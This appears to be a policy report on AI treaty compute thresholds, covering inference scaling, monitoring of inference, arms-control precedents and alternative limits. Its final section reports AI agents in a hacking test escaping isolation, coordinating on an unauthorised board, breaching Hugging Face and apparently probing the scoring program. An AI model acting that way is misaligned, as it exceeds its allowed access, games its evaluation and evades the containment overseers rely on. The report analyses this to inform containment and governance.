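To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts this difference at 1.4 factors of ten, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.2 factors of ten. The corrected figure is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, and it makes inference a slightly better substitute for training than Ruiloba Portilla claims. On the long-document test, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about ten times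 as many tokens.

A token count is only a rough measure of inference compute, because a larger model does more computation per token. Pistillo and Villalobos note that, under the usual scaling rule, a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. A model with ten times the training compute would use about 3.2 times as much computation per token, so generating 14 times as many tokens with the smaller model would take only about 4.5 times as many FLOP as the larger model uses. Many recent models depart from this rule, so the true multiple could be anywhere between 4.5 and 14.

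OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company released them on the same day and trained one with nine times as much compute as the other. MIRI's cap falls between them, with gpt-oss-20b trained on about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP and gpt-oss-120b on about 4.9 × 10^24. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much from each additional token. But on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more per token.

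The larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla concludes at one point that inference replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks, but this comparison suggests the opposite. If the small model gains less from extra tokens on a hard task, it has more trouble compensating for its smaller training run. That is encouraging for a compute cap, since the tasks that most worry MIRI's drafters are hard and long. But each slope comes from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, and both models come from one company.

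The wider analysis has weaknesses too, most of which Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. The data are limited, the benchmarks lean towards science and mathematics, and most training-compute figures for closed models are estimates. The curves mostly compare different models rather than one model using more and more tokens, and they may flatten partly because no score can exceed 100%.

The most serious gap in Ruiloba Portilla's study is that it does not cover inference scaling by making repeated attempts and selecting the best. Pistillo and Villalobos's highest gains, in mathematics and coding, rely on this method, so the plateaus in the study's data may not apply to it.

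### Where the plateau stops a small model

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need 100 to 10,000 times the ordinary inference compute to match one trained with 10^26 FLOP. At 1,000 times, a thousand-token answer takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, could produce one in about two minutes even at a tenth of their full speed, or almost 700 a day. Someone who needs only a few good answers would therefore have enough hardware.

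A more important limit is that gains from extra inference level off. On Pistillo and Villalobos's figures, this happens for most tasks after 100 to 1,000 times more inference, so a 10^24 model could reach at most about the level of a 10^26 model, which is below Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26. In mathematics and coding, the limit would be between 10^27 and 10^28, which is more than anyone is known to have used for training. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* also finds that training and inference can be traded for each other only within a limited range, often a few factors of ten.

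These ceilings can rise, because developers keep finding ways to use more inference productively. Ord points out that on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Forethought adds that o3's scores had not yet levelled off. This suggests that an estimate of the plateau made in one year may be too low a few years later, though it does not prove that a model of o1-mini's size could use that much compute productively, since o3 is a different and better model.

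Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest that a large model would stay ahead of a small one if both used more inference. Ord similarly says that compute thresholds remain useful because the most capable models will probably still be those that took the most compute. This supports using a threshold as a trigger more than as a cap. A cap fails if a 10^24 model becomes dangerous with heavy inference, even if a banned 10^26 model would have been more capable.

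People could also use more inference on existing large models, and a user who wanted the best possible answers would start with one of those. Grok 4's scores already include some of the benefit, because it is a reasoning model. But the draft would not stop people from building better ways to run many copies of a model and select among their answers.

### Fewer copies at a higher cost

Heavy inference is expensive, which could make the resulting systems less dangerous. Ord notes that a company that has just trained a leading model can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the number would be in the millions. If each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, the company can run only 1% as many tasks. The first AI systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people. Governments and safety researchers would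 then have some time to study the systems before companies used them widely.

Stolen or published parameters would also be less valuable, because whoever had them would still need to pay for the computation. This helps a treaty, because a group that wanted to use such a model to replace many workers, run a vast hacking campaign or do large-scale AI research would need a large data centre, which inspectors have a good chance of finding.

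The cost of inference scaling does little to prevent misuse that needs only a few answers. Ord's example is someone seeking information that would help them obtain chemical or biological weapons. Such a person would not mind paying 1,000 times the usual price for a good answer, and inference scaling increases the number of models that could provide one. Other users can also spend heavily on a few important questions while running everything else at ordinary cost. A larger pre-trained model does not allow this, because it costs more to run on every question.

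The extra expense may also be temporary. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that it may not last because the price of reaching a given capability drops so fast. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while total compute capacity grew 2.6x. A treaty that restricted new chips and more efficient methods would slow this trend. Without such restrictions, a system that few users can afford at first could become affordable to many within a couple of years.

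### Using inference to train a better model

A developer would no longer need heavy inference for each use if it could train the benefits into the model itself. In a method called iterated distillation and amplification, the developer uses extra inference to get better answers than the model would normally give, trains a new model of the same size to produce those answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. This resembles ordinary distillation, except that the teacher is the same model run with more inference.

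Using more computing at the time of use has already worked in the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random play. In each round of training, it played 25,000 games against itself, calling the model more than a thousand times to search possible moves before choosing each one. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves this search picked and the winner of each game. After about 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none.

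After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, against 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and a little over 3,000 for the best human players. With search switched off, the final model was rated 3,055, the level of a professional player. After training, it could find many of the strong moves without search that it had once needed search to find.

Ord thinks the same process could work for language models but says it is far from certain. The gains might stop after a few rounds, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and mathematics and programming offer similarly reliable feedback, but most other work does not. The process might therefore produce a model that is superhuman in a few subjects and ordinary elsewhere. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any company use the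 method successfully on a language model, though OpenAI had reportedly used many runs of o1 to help train o3.

Ruiloba Portilla found indirect evidence that two of the conditions are in place. Developers are building models that are cheap to run. Models shrink by about 42% a year relative to the size that the standard scaling law recommends for their training compute. Running them is also becoming much cheaper. Across several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the lowest cost of running the index with a model that reached each level fell by a median of 73x a year.

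That number is very uncertain. A weighted average of the same data gives 32,000x a year, mostly because o1's very high price distorted one of the lines. Without that line, the average is 27x a year. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell only 5x to 10x a year. All of these studies measure prices, which also depend on hardware and competition. Still, even the slower rate would make model-written training data much cheaper within a few years. None of this proves that companies are running such a loop, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges.

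The process would be hard to regulate under a treaty that limits individual training runs. Much of the computation would go into writing answers, which MIRI's draft does not count. Ord calculates that AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 rounds. If a language model needed as many, each round of training could stay far below MIRI's Post-training Threshold, and inspectors would have to decide whether to count the rounds as one long run or as more than a thousand short ones.

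A model's size may also limit how much it can learn. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a critical size cannot learn rare and complex tasks, however much data they get, because common tasks use up their capacity. If this also applies to data that a model writes for itself, a 10^24 FLOP cap would indirectly limit how much a model can learn from such data, because the cap discourages developers from training very large models.

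### Counting inference towards a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting extra inference into training compute and adding it to a model's total. They describe a model trained with 10^24 FLOP whose ordinary inference uses about 10^11 FLOP. If the developer used 10^15 instead, Pistillo and Villalobos would count the extra inference as a hundredfold increase in training compute, bringing the total to 10^26, above the EU threshold. They call this increase in inference three factors of ten, although it is four. Correcting the error barely changes the result by their estimates, because gains on most tasks have levelled off by then.

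They think heavy inference may be too expensive for developers to use as a loophole, which would make the rule unnecessary. They also think the rule would be difficult to enforce in mathematics and coding, where inference can replace so much training that regulators would need to watch hundreds of models, including some trained with as little as 10^23 or even 10^22 FLOP.

Suppose a training cap is meant to prevent everything that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could do with ordinary inference. If extra inference can substitute for 100 times more training compute, the cap has to fall to 10^22 FLOP, which is where monitoring begins in MIRI's draft. For mathematics and coding, it would have to fall to between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP.

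Forethought raises the deeper objection that thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, whereas this rule would regulate how people use them. The same model would be legal for a user who asked for quick answers and illegal for one who let it run for an hour on one question. A company that runs its own model could enforce such a limit on its customers, but nobody could enforce it on people who had downloaded the parameters.

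Ord suggests keeping the limit on the model itself but lowering it for models post-trained for long reasoning, for example from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24. MIRI's separate limit on post-training already works a little like this, since it restricts the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length. But Phi-4-reasoning learned to do so with a tiny fraction of the compute that MIRI's limit allows.

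Another option is to test models with a lot of inference compute. The EU AI Act's code of practice already requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess a model's risks. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* proposes also requiring providers to declare the most reasoning they allow per request and to test for dangerous abilities at that level.

This would make tests more realistic, and safety institutes could adopt it without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. But the declared maximum is of little use for open models, because users choose their own settings. Agents are also difficult to test this way, since they may call a model hundreds of times in a single task. And a treaty cannot use these tests to set its cap in advance, only to lower it after they show that a legal model is more dangerous than expected.

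### Monitoring inference

If a rule depends on how people run a model, somebody has to check how they run it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to do this, such as counting the tokens each customer uses, checking customers' identities, filtering answers, and using secure chips that certify which program they ran. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already has in production.

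Ansari then rated each method against developers, companies that run models, users, and people who retrain models, at three levels of resources for each group. Thirteen of the 20 methods were adequate against users with few resources. Seventeen were inadequate against a state that runs the model itself, and the other three offered partial protection.

The reason is that nearly all of these methods need the cooperation of whoever runs the model. A state with its own data centre could switch off the filters and falsify the logs. The partial exceptions are secure chips, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and limits on the rate of requests. Signatures are the most robust because a state could forge one only by stealing or corrupting the signing keys. The partial rating for request limits seems generous, because it is justified only if a state would still need a commercial platform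 to operate at scale.

The five methods that Ansari considers most useful for an international agreement do little better. They are monitoring where inference happens, restricting it to agreed places, secure chips, signatures, and reports on capability tests. Only secure chips and signatures were even partly effective against a state running its own models.

These ratings are one person's judgements. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings of how ready the methods are and agreed exactly on five, but did not check the ratings against each adversary. Ansari also looked at what commercial providers offer now. A treaty with inspectors in every declared data centre would have a considerable advantage, because the state would no longer control all the evidence. Under MIRI's draft, large groups of chips would already be in such data centres, and inspectors could at least see which models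 were running there.

Inspectors would find it difficult to tell heavy inference from ordinary use. Ansari warns that any method that identifies capable systems by their compute use will become less reliable as models become more efficient, a problem that training thresholds share. Inspectors could learn more by reading people's questions and the model's answers, but governments and companies would resist that as surveillance of private communications. A limit on how many chips may run AI would not require reading anything, but it would go far beyond a limit on training.

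None of these methods helps when someone runs an open model on their own computer, because there is no provider to monitor. Ansari's fallback is to control the chips. MIRI's draft does this for groups of more than 16 H100s, but a group just small enough to stay unregistered could still produce hundreds of answers a day that each use far more computing than usual.

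## What happened when earlier agreements limited what could be counted?

Arms-control negotiators have often limited something they could count instead of the danger itself. Governments and companies usually built up to the limit and put more effort into whatever the rule left out, as AI developers could under a training-compute cap. The limits still had some effect, but less when what they left out was a good substitute for what they counted.

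### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build battleships that none of them could easily afford. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 ended the race. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, the largest gun-armed warships. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches in calibre. Aircraft carriers had separate, smaller totals.

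The treaty limited every other warship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. Most cruisers of the First World War had been about half that size, with smaller guns. After 1922 all five navies designed new cruisers close to both limits. Naval historians call these ships treaty cruisers. They include Britain's Kent class, the American Pensacola class and Japan's Myoko class, though the Myoko class exceeded the tonnage limit.

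Negotiators closed that gap eight years later, in the London treaty of 1930, by limiting the total cruiser tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan. *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) also limited most submarines to 2,000 tons, excluding fuel, lubricating oil and water, and to 5.1-inch guns. It set separate limits for heavy cruisers, which had guns larger than 6.1 inches, and light cruisers. Japan then built the Mogami class, large ships with fifteen 6.1-inch guns that counted as light cruisers, and refitted them with 8-inch guns after the treaty lapsed.

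Money and shipyard space also moved to aircraft carriers. The 1922 treaty let each country make two carriers of up to 33,000 tons out of capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. According to a U.S. Navy history, countries had by then used most of their battleship allowances but little of their carrier allowances. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the Lexington and the Saratoga. Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The drafters had put their tightest limits on battleships, which worried them most in 1922, but within twenty years carriers had replaced battleships as the main weapon at sea.

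Even so, the treaty largely achieved its main aim. The five navies abandoned their capital-ship programmes. According to *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), a set of slides from the naval war game company Admiralty Trilogy, they had to scrap over 1.6 million tons and kept about 1.8 million. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, describes a ten-year holiday in battleship building, with exceptions for a few ships. The United States and Japan laid down no new battleships until 1937, after the treaty had expired.

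Cruisers were a poor substitute for battleships, because a 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns could not fight a 35,000-ton one with 16-inch guns. The treaty ended because Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* reports that Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, had accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 because the Americans would have to shrink theirs too. Once Japan's leaders no longer thought the treaty was a good bargain, a better way of counting ships would not have kept them in it.

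### Launchers and warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the two SALT I agreements. One of them froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, both underground silos and submarine tubes, for five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States kept 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union 1,618. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads, so both countries could fit each missile with several warheads that hit separate targets, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles).

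The table gives estimates by Norris, Arkin and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*. Bombers count as launchers here, although SALT I did not limit them.

| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 2,167 | 7,601 | 2,207 | 2,573 |
| 1977 | 2,092 | 10,580 | 2,562 | 4,242 |
| 1980 | 2,022 | 10,608 | 2,545 | 7,480 |

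The change is clearest in Soviet land-based missiles. Between 1972 and 1980 their launchers fell from 1,547 to 1,398, while the warheads on them rose from 1,547 to 5,002. Podvig (2008) reconstructed this programme from Soviet archives in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* and found that by 1978–79 almost 500 missiles carried more than 3,000 warheads. Over the same eight years, the number of warheads on American submarines doubled while the number of launch tubes fell by 64.

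The Soviet numbers are tentative, because Moscow published almost nothing and Norris and colleagues generally assumed that each missile carried its maximum load. The US Defense Department's public estimates are lower for both countries but show the same growth, with Soviet warheads rising from 2,500 in mid-1972 to 6,000 at the start of 1980.

Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them. SIPRI's *The technology of verification* dates the ability to spot silos from orbit to 1961. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both sides checked compliance with SALT I by satellite, without inspectors. A satellite cannot see how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* says counting them would have required on-site inspections, which Moscow refused. Missiles were also harder to count than launchers.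 The Congressional Research Service warned in 1982 that if a treaty cut missiles but left their silos standing, a country could secretly put extra missiles in them.

Verification was only part of the reason. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* says that the United States had MIRVs about five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and that the negotiators therefore placed no restrictions on them. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office also attributes the lower American launcher limits to the country's technological lead. A country that is ahead in something uncounted has little reason to propose counting it. In an AI treaty, the country with the best training methods might accept a FLOP limit because it would not restrict those methods.

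The uncounted growth also increased suspicion. According to Podvig, American intelligence knew the number of Soviet missiles but struggled to estimate their accuracy. It estimated that the improved missiles of the late 1970s typically missed by 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners put the figure at 350 to 400. American analysts worried that a Soviet first strike could soon destroy about 90% of their land-based missiles. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier. By then the fear had helped to justify new American missiles and the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence programme. An AI treaty could create the same suspicion if each side knew the other's FLOP totals but had to guess how good its models were.

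SALT I did stop some of the growth in the weapons it counted. The number of Soviet land-based launchers rose by about 200 a year from 1967 to 1971, but after 1972 it levelled off and then fell. It is less clear how much of this the agreement caused. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, concede that the Soviet Union might not have planned to build more, but point out that it could not do so for five years without breaking the agreement.

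The other SALT I agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, worked better. It limited each country to 200 and later 100 interceptors for shooting down incoming missiles, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A hundred interceptors could not protect a country from thousands of warheads even if every interceptor hit its target, so neither side could gain much by improving its interceptors. This is the best precedent for a very low compute cap, because if a limit is far enough below the dangerous level, moderate improvements in quality are not enough to reach that level.

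The two countries did not limit warheads until START I, which they signed in 1991. The text in Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START 1 Treaty* allows each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads "attributed" to them, with at most 4,900 on missiles. Each missile counted as carrying the number of warheads agreed for its type, and inspectors visited bases to check that none carried more.

New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile. But it counted every bomber as one warhead, according to the text in Atomwaffen A-Z's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Under that rule, the 5,070 weapons that Norris and colleagues assign to American bombers in 1987 would have counted as 361. So even the most precise of these treaties left a large gap in its count. Negotiators had needed 19 years to limit warheads at all, and by 1987 the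 Soviet total had already quadrupled to more than 10,000.

### Chips designed around an export rule

The closest case in AI is an American export rule, though it is a national law and not a treaty. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score is roughly the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both thresholds.

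Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The H800 followed, with the H100's rate cut from 900 to 400. Both chips did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals. The slower connection matters when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineers can partly work around it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, using about three times as many FLOP as MIRI's cap would allow.

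In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange threshold, so that any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also covered weaker chips that had high performance for their size, since a buyer could otherwise wire many of them together. Nvidia then made the H20, which scores about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's 15,840. But the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, and memory speed often limits how quickly a model writes its answers. The revised limit therefore restricted training much more than inference. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20 as well, but it relented that summer.

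The controls still made a difference. Chinese companies could no longer openly buy the best chips, and DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the export ban was a bigger problem for the company than money. The Commerce Department needed only a year to fix the first version, because it could change the rule without anyone else's consent. Under a treaty, a country whose companies had found a loophole would help decide whether to close it. Drafters can anticipate some of these loopholes. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, limits unmonitored chips and counts chips as one cluster if they share a site or a job, even when the connection between them is slow.

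### Chemical weapons: a ban by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all toxic chemicals and their ingredients unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. Its three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what states must declare and where inspectors go, but a chemical can be an illegal weapon without being on any of them.

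This closes the gap that states exploited with treaty cruisers and MIRVs. Chlorine is on none of the lists, because factories and waterworks use it in huge quantities, but attackers in Syria still violated the convention when they used it as a weapon. States added the Novichok nerve agents to the lists only in 2019, a year after someone used one in an attempted murder in Salisbury, England, but making one to kill people was already illegal. The lists still matter because inspectors spend most of their time on listed chemicals, and for two decades nobody had to declare Novichoks. The convention's main achievement is that by July 2023 its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

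*A Draft of a Treaty* models its governing bodies on those of the organisation that implements this convention. Its structure is also similar, combining an outright ban on superintelligence with FLOP limits that inspectors can check. It connects the two by presuming that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption doesn't apply to a developer who stays within the limits.

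Purpose is also harder to judge in AI. Nerve agents have few peaceful uses, while a more capable language model has thousands. And a developer could build a superintelligence without meaning to. The draft's commentary contrasts this risk with an international ban on blinding laser weapons, which covers lasers designed to blind people and does not try to prevent accidental ones. The draft therefore also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, which leaves inspectors to decide which advances count.

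### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference is speed. Soviet warheads per launcher rose from 1.2 to 2.9 between 1972 and 1980, a factor of 2.5, or about 12% a year. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls 3x a year, the rate MIRI cited, it falls by a factor of 2.5 in ten months.

There was also a limit to how many warheads MIRVs could add. A missile can lift only so much weight, SALT I did not allow significantly larger silos, and its successor, SALT II, moderately limited warheads per missile. The biggest Soviet missile went from eight warheads to ten. Podvig notes that some American projections had the Soviet Union reaching 14,000 land-based warheads by the mid-1980s, but Norris and colleagues estimate that the total levelled off at about 6,400. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how much capability a developer can get from 10^24 FLOP.

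Slow corrections would therefore do much more harm to an AI treaty. Negotiators took eight years to limit total cruiser tonnage. If algorithms kept improving 3x a year for that long, the compute needed to match Grok 4 would fall to less than 10^23 FLOP. To avoid such a delay, *A Draft of a Treaty* gives its 15-member council 24 hours to reach consensus on a new threshold, after which a majority vote decides. Unlike the version by Scher and colleagues, it does not give the United States and China vetoes.

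Partial failure would also be more dangerous with an AI treaty. SALT I was meant to preserve a balance, which can survive some error. Podvig points out that even without its land-based missiles, the United States could have destroyed more than 70% of the Soviet economy. The commentary in *A Draft of a Treaty* credits the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. The commentary also argues that even one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. If so, an AI treaty that let four states build one would have failed, and none of these earlier agreements would have been strict enough.

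An AI treaty has one advantage over the earlier agreements. Every navy wanted cruisers and both superpowers wanted more warheads, but a government that accepted MIRI's view that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, would have no reason to look for a lawful way to build one. It might still want a model just short of superintelligence, for hacking or for its economy, and would then have a strong reason to train right up to the limit.

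## What else could a treaty limit, and would it fit the danger better?

Nuclear negotiators counted launchers until inspectors could count warheads. An AI treaty could likewise limit something other than training compute. Existing laws and proposals suggest five options: chips, the number of models, the number of running copies, the abilities a model shows in tests, and the size of the developer. A good quantity to limit would be one that tracks the danger, that rivals could check, and that is known before anyone can do harm. Training compute is fairly easy to check and known in advance, but it tracks the danger only roughly.

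Drafters have also considered other properties of a model. Scholefield and colleagues report that the campaign group PauseAI includes parameter count in its proposed threshold. Parameter count rises with training compute and is harder to monitor, so it adds little. The quality of training data matters more, but nobody has a standard way to measure it.

### Chips and clusters

A chip limit restricts how much computing a group can do per second, whatever it uses the chips for. It covers most of what a training cap misses, because post-training, generating training examples for a smaller model, long reasoning and running thousands of agents all need chips. Scher and colleagues use their limit of 16 H100-equivalents mainly to support the training cap. A treaty could instead make the chip limit the main rule and let larger clusters run only work that inspectors had approved.

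The limit still allows a lot of training at the lower thresholds. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the cap but only a week to reach the Monitored Threshold. In a year, a group with an unregistered cluster could do about fifty runs at the Monitored Threshold, or five as large as Nvidia's reasoning training for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Scher and colleagues think training on this scale probably poses minimal risk.

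Scher and colleagues also doubt that inspectors could enforce a much lower limit. They think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters below 100 may be quite hard to find. For comparison, President Biden's executive order required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second, according to Ansari. That is about 100,000 H100s, over 6,000 times MIRI's limit.

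Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals that rely on controlling hardware. Under any of them, inspectors would have to stop registered chips from being used to break the rules, bring newly made chips under control and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten believe a strict regime could handle registered chips, since inspectors could cut the power to a whole building as a last resort. It could also track new ones, because the supply chain is concentrated. Three companies, for example, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. As the limit falls, finding undeclared chips is the first of the three tasks to become infeasible.

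Epoch AI's figures suggest how many chips might be hidden. It has identified facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. If only 300,000 had unknown owners, they could fill almost 19,000 clusters of sixteen chips. Two of the eight proposals include no method for finding hidden chips.

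This problem is worst on the day the treaty starts. If inspectors tracked every chip made afterwards, the stock of hidden chips could only shrink, and Scher and colleagues note that AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years. But each hidden chip would also become more useful as algorithms improved. If algorithms became 3x more efficient each year, a job that needs 16 H100s today would need about five next year and less than one after three years. A chip limit becomes too loose for the same reason as a training cap.

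Developers might also divide a training run among many sites. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a blog post from late 2024, points out that almost everyone in AI research would benefit from learning to do this well. Large companies want to combine their data centres, universities want to pool small clusters, and Chinese developers want to make the most of scarce chips. The post is cautious about how far the method can go, because sites must constantly exchange model updates and distance slows the exchange.

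MIRI's draft treats chips on the same job as one cluster, so splitting an illegal run across sites would not make it legal. The draft also limits a cluster's total memory, partly to make such splitting harder. But a split run would be harder to find, because inspectors would have to connect many small sites that each looked lawful.

Some limits could be built into chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that includes tamper-proof hardware to stop a chip after a set number of operations. Nobody has a working version. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, plus four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Scher and colleagues think engineers could fit them to existing chips in one to two years, after the initial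 research, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. In either case, the first years of a treaty would depend on inspectors, cameras and power meters. A power meter can show that a data centre is busy, but Ansari notes that it cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

Cutting the number of chips would slow a state that left the treaty more than monitoring them would. MIRI's draft allows annual limits on chip production but leaves existing chips in place, so such a state could quickly start a large training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would give other governments much more time to respond. But dismantling them would also shut down most of the AI services people now use, so few governments would sign a treaty that required it.

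### The number of models

A treaty could limit how many powerful models exist, as arms-control treaties limit warheads. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass various training-compute thresholds by 2028. They project the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1x a year in their median case, and assume that 30% to 40% of it goes to training models for release. They then divide that compute among models of different sizes, based on how it was divided from 2017 to 2023.

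| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 (9 to 56) |

These forecasts are uncertain even for the near future. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, more than twice Epoch AI's figure of about ten. They checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their intervals, but this was a weak test because they had used data from those years to build the method. Their estimate for 2024 is a somewhat better test. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of the year's largest model to its actual value.

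The forecasts help a regulator plan how many inspectors or testers it needs. They are also a good argument against fixed triggers, which would cover more models every year. Kumar and Manning therefore examine a threshold that moves with the largest model. The median forecast for new models within a factor of ten of the largest stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of about 6 to 35.

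A threshold that moves with the largest models doesn't track danger well, though it would help a regulator by keeping the workload steady. A threshold ten times lower than Grok 4's training compute would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's o3, which ties with Grok 4 on capability, might escape it, and DeepSeek-R1 certainly would. If developers kept building bigger models, the threshold would rise too, so a model that counted as dangerous one year could go unexamined the next. If a cap stopped the largest models from growing, the threshold would stay fixed.

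A more basic problem with limiting the number of models is that one model can do all the harm. A company can run copies of it on all the chips it owns, and anyone can download it if the developer publishes the parameters. MIRI's drafters would consider a treaty a failure if it cut the number of frontier models from eighty to five but one of the five was a superintelligence.

Fewer projects could still mean fewer accidents. If ten laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 9.6%. With one equally careful laboratory, it would be 1%. This is the best argument for putting the most advanced work in a single international institution. Scholefield and colleagues describe several proposals of this kind. One would allow only a joint laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and forbid everyone, including that laboratory, to exceed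 2.5 × 10^25. Another would give a multinational consortium the sole right to exceed 10^24. These proposals limit the number of developers, but they still need a compute threshold to define which models the single laboratory would control.

Rivals could not easily verify how many models a state has, either. A model is a file, so a state could keep an undeclared one on ordinary storage drives, where satellites could not detect it. Inspectors could count declared training runs, but then they would already be monitoring compute.

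### Running copies

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR, which published its findings in August, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

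No one could have foreseen this from a training-compute total. The same model would have done Hugging Face no damage on a properly sealed network. MIRI's draft lets inspectors pause a training run that shows worrying behaviour, but it gives them no similar power over agents built on existing models, even in a badly contained test.

A limit on the number of copies would also have missed it, because any limit that allowed normal commercial services would easily allow 1,200 agents. Containment failed, and a treaty could address that by requiring isolated networks for hacking tests, outside checks before they start, and rapid reports when something escapes. A rule that began only when a company released a model would not have covered this test, which had no customers.

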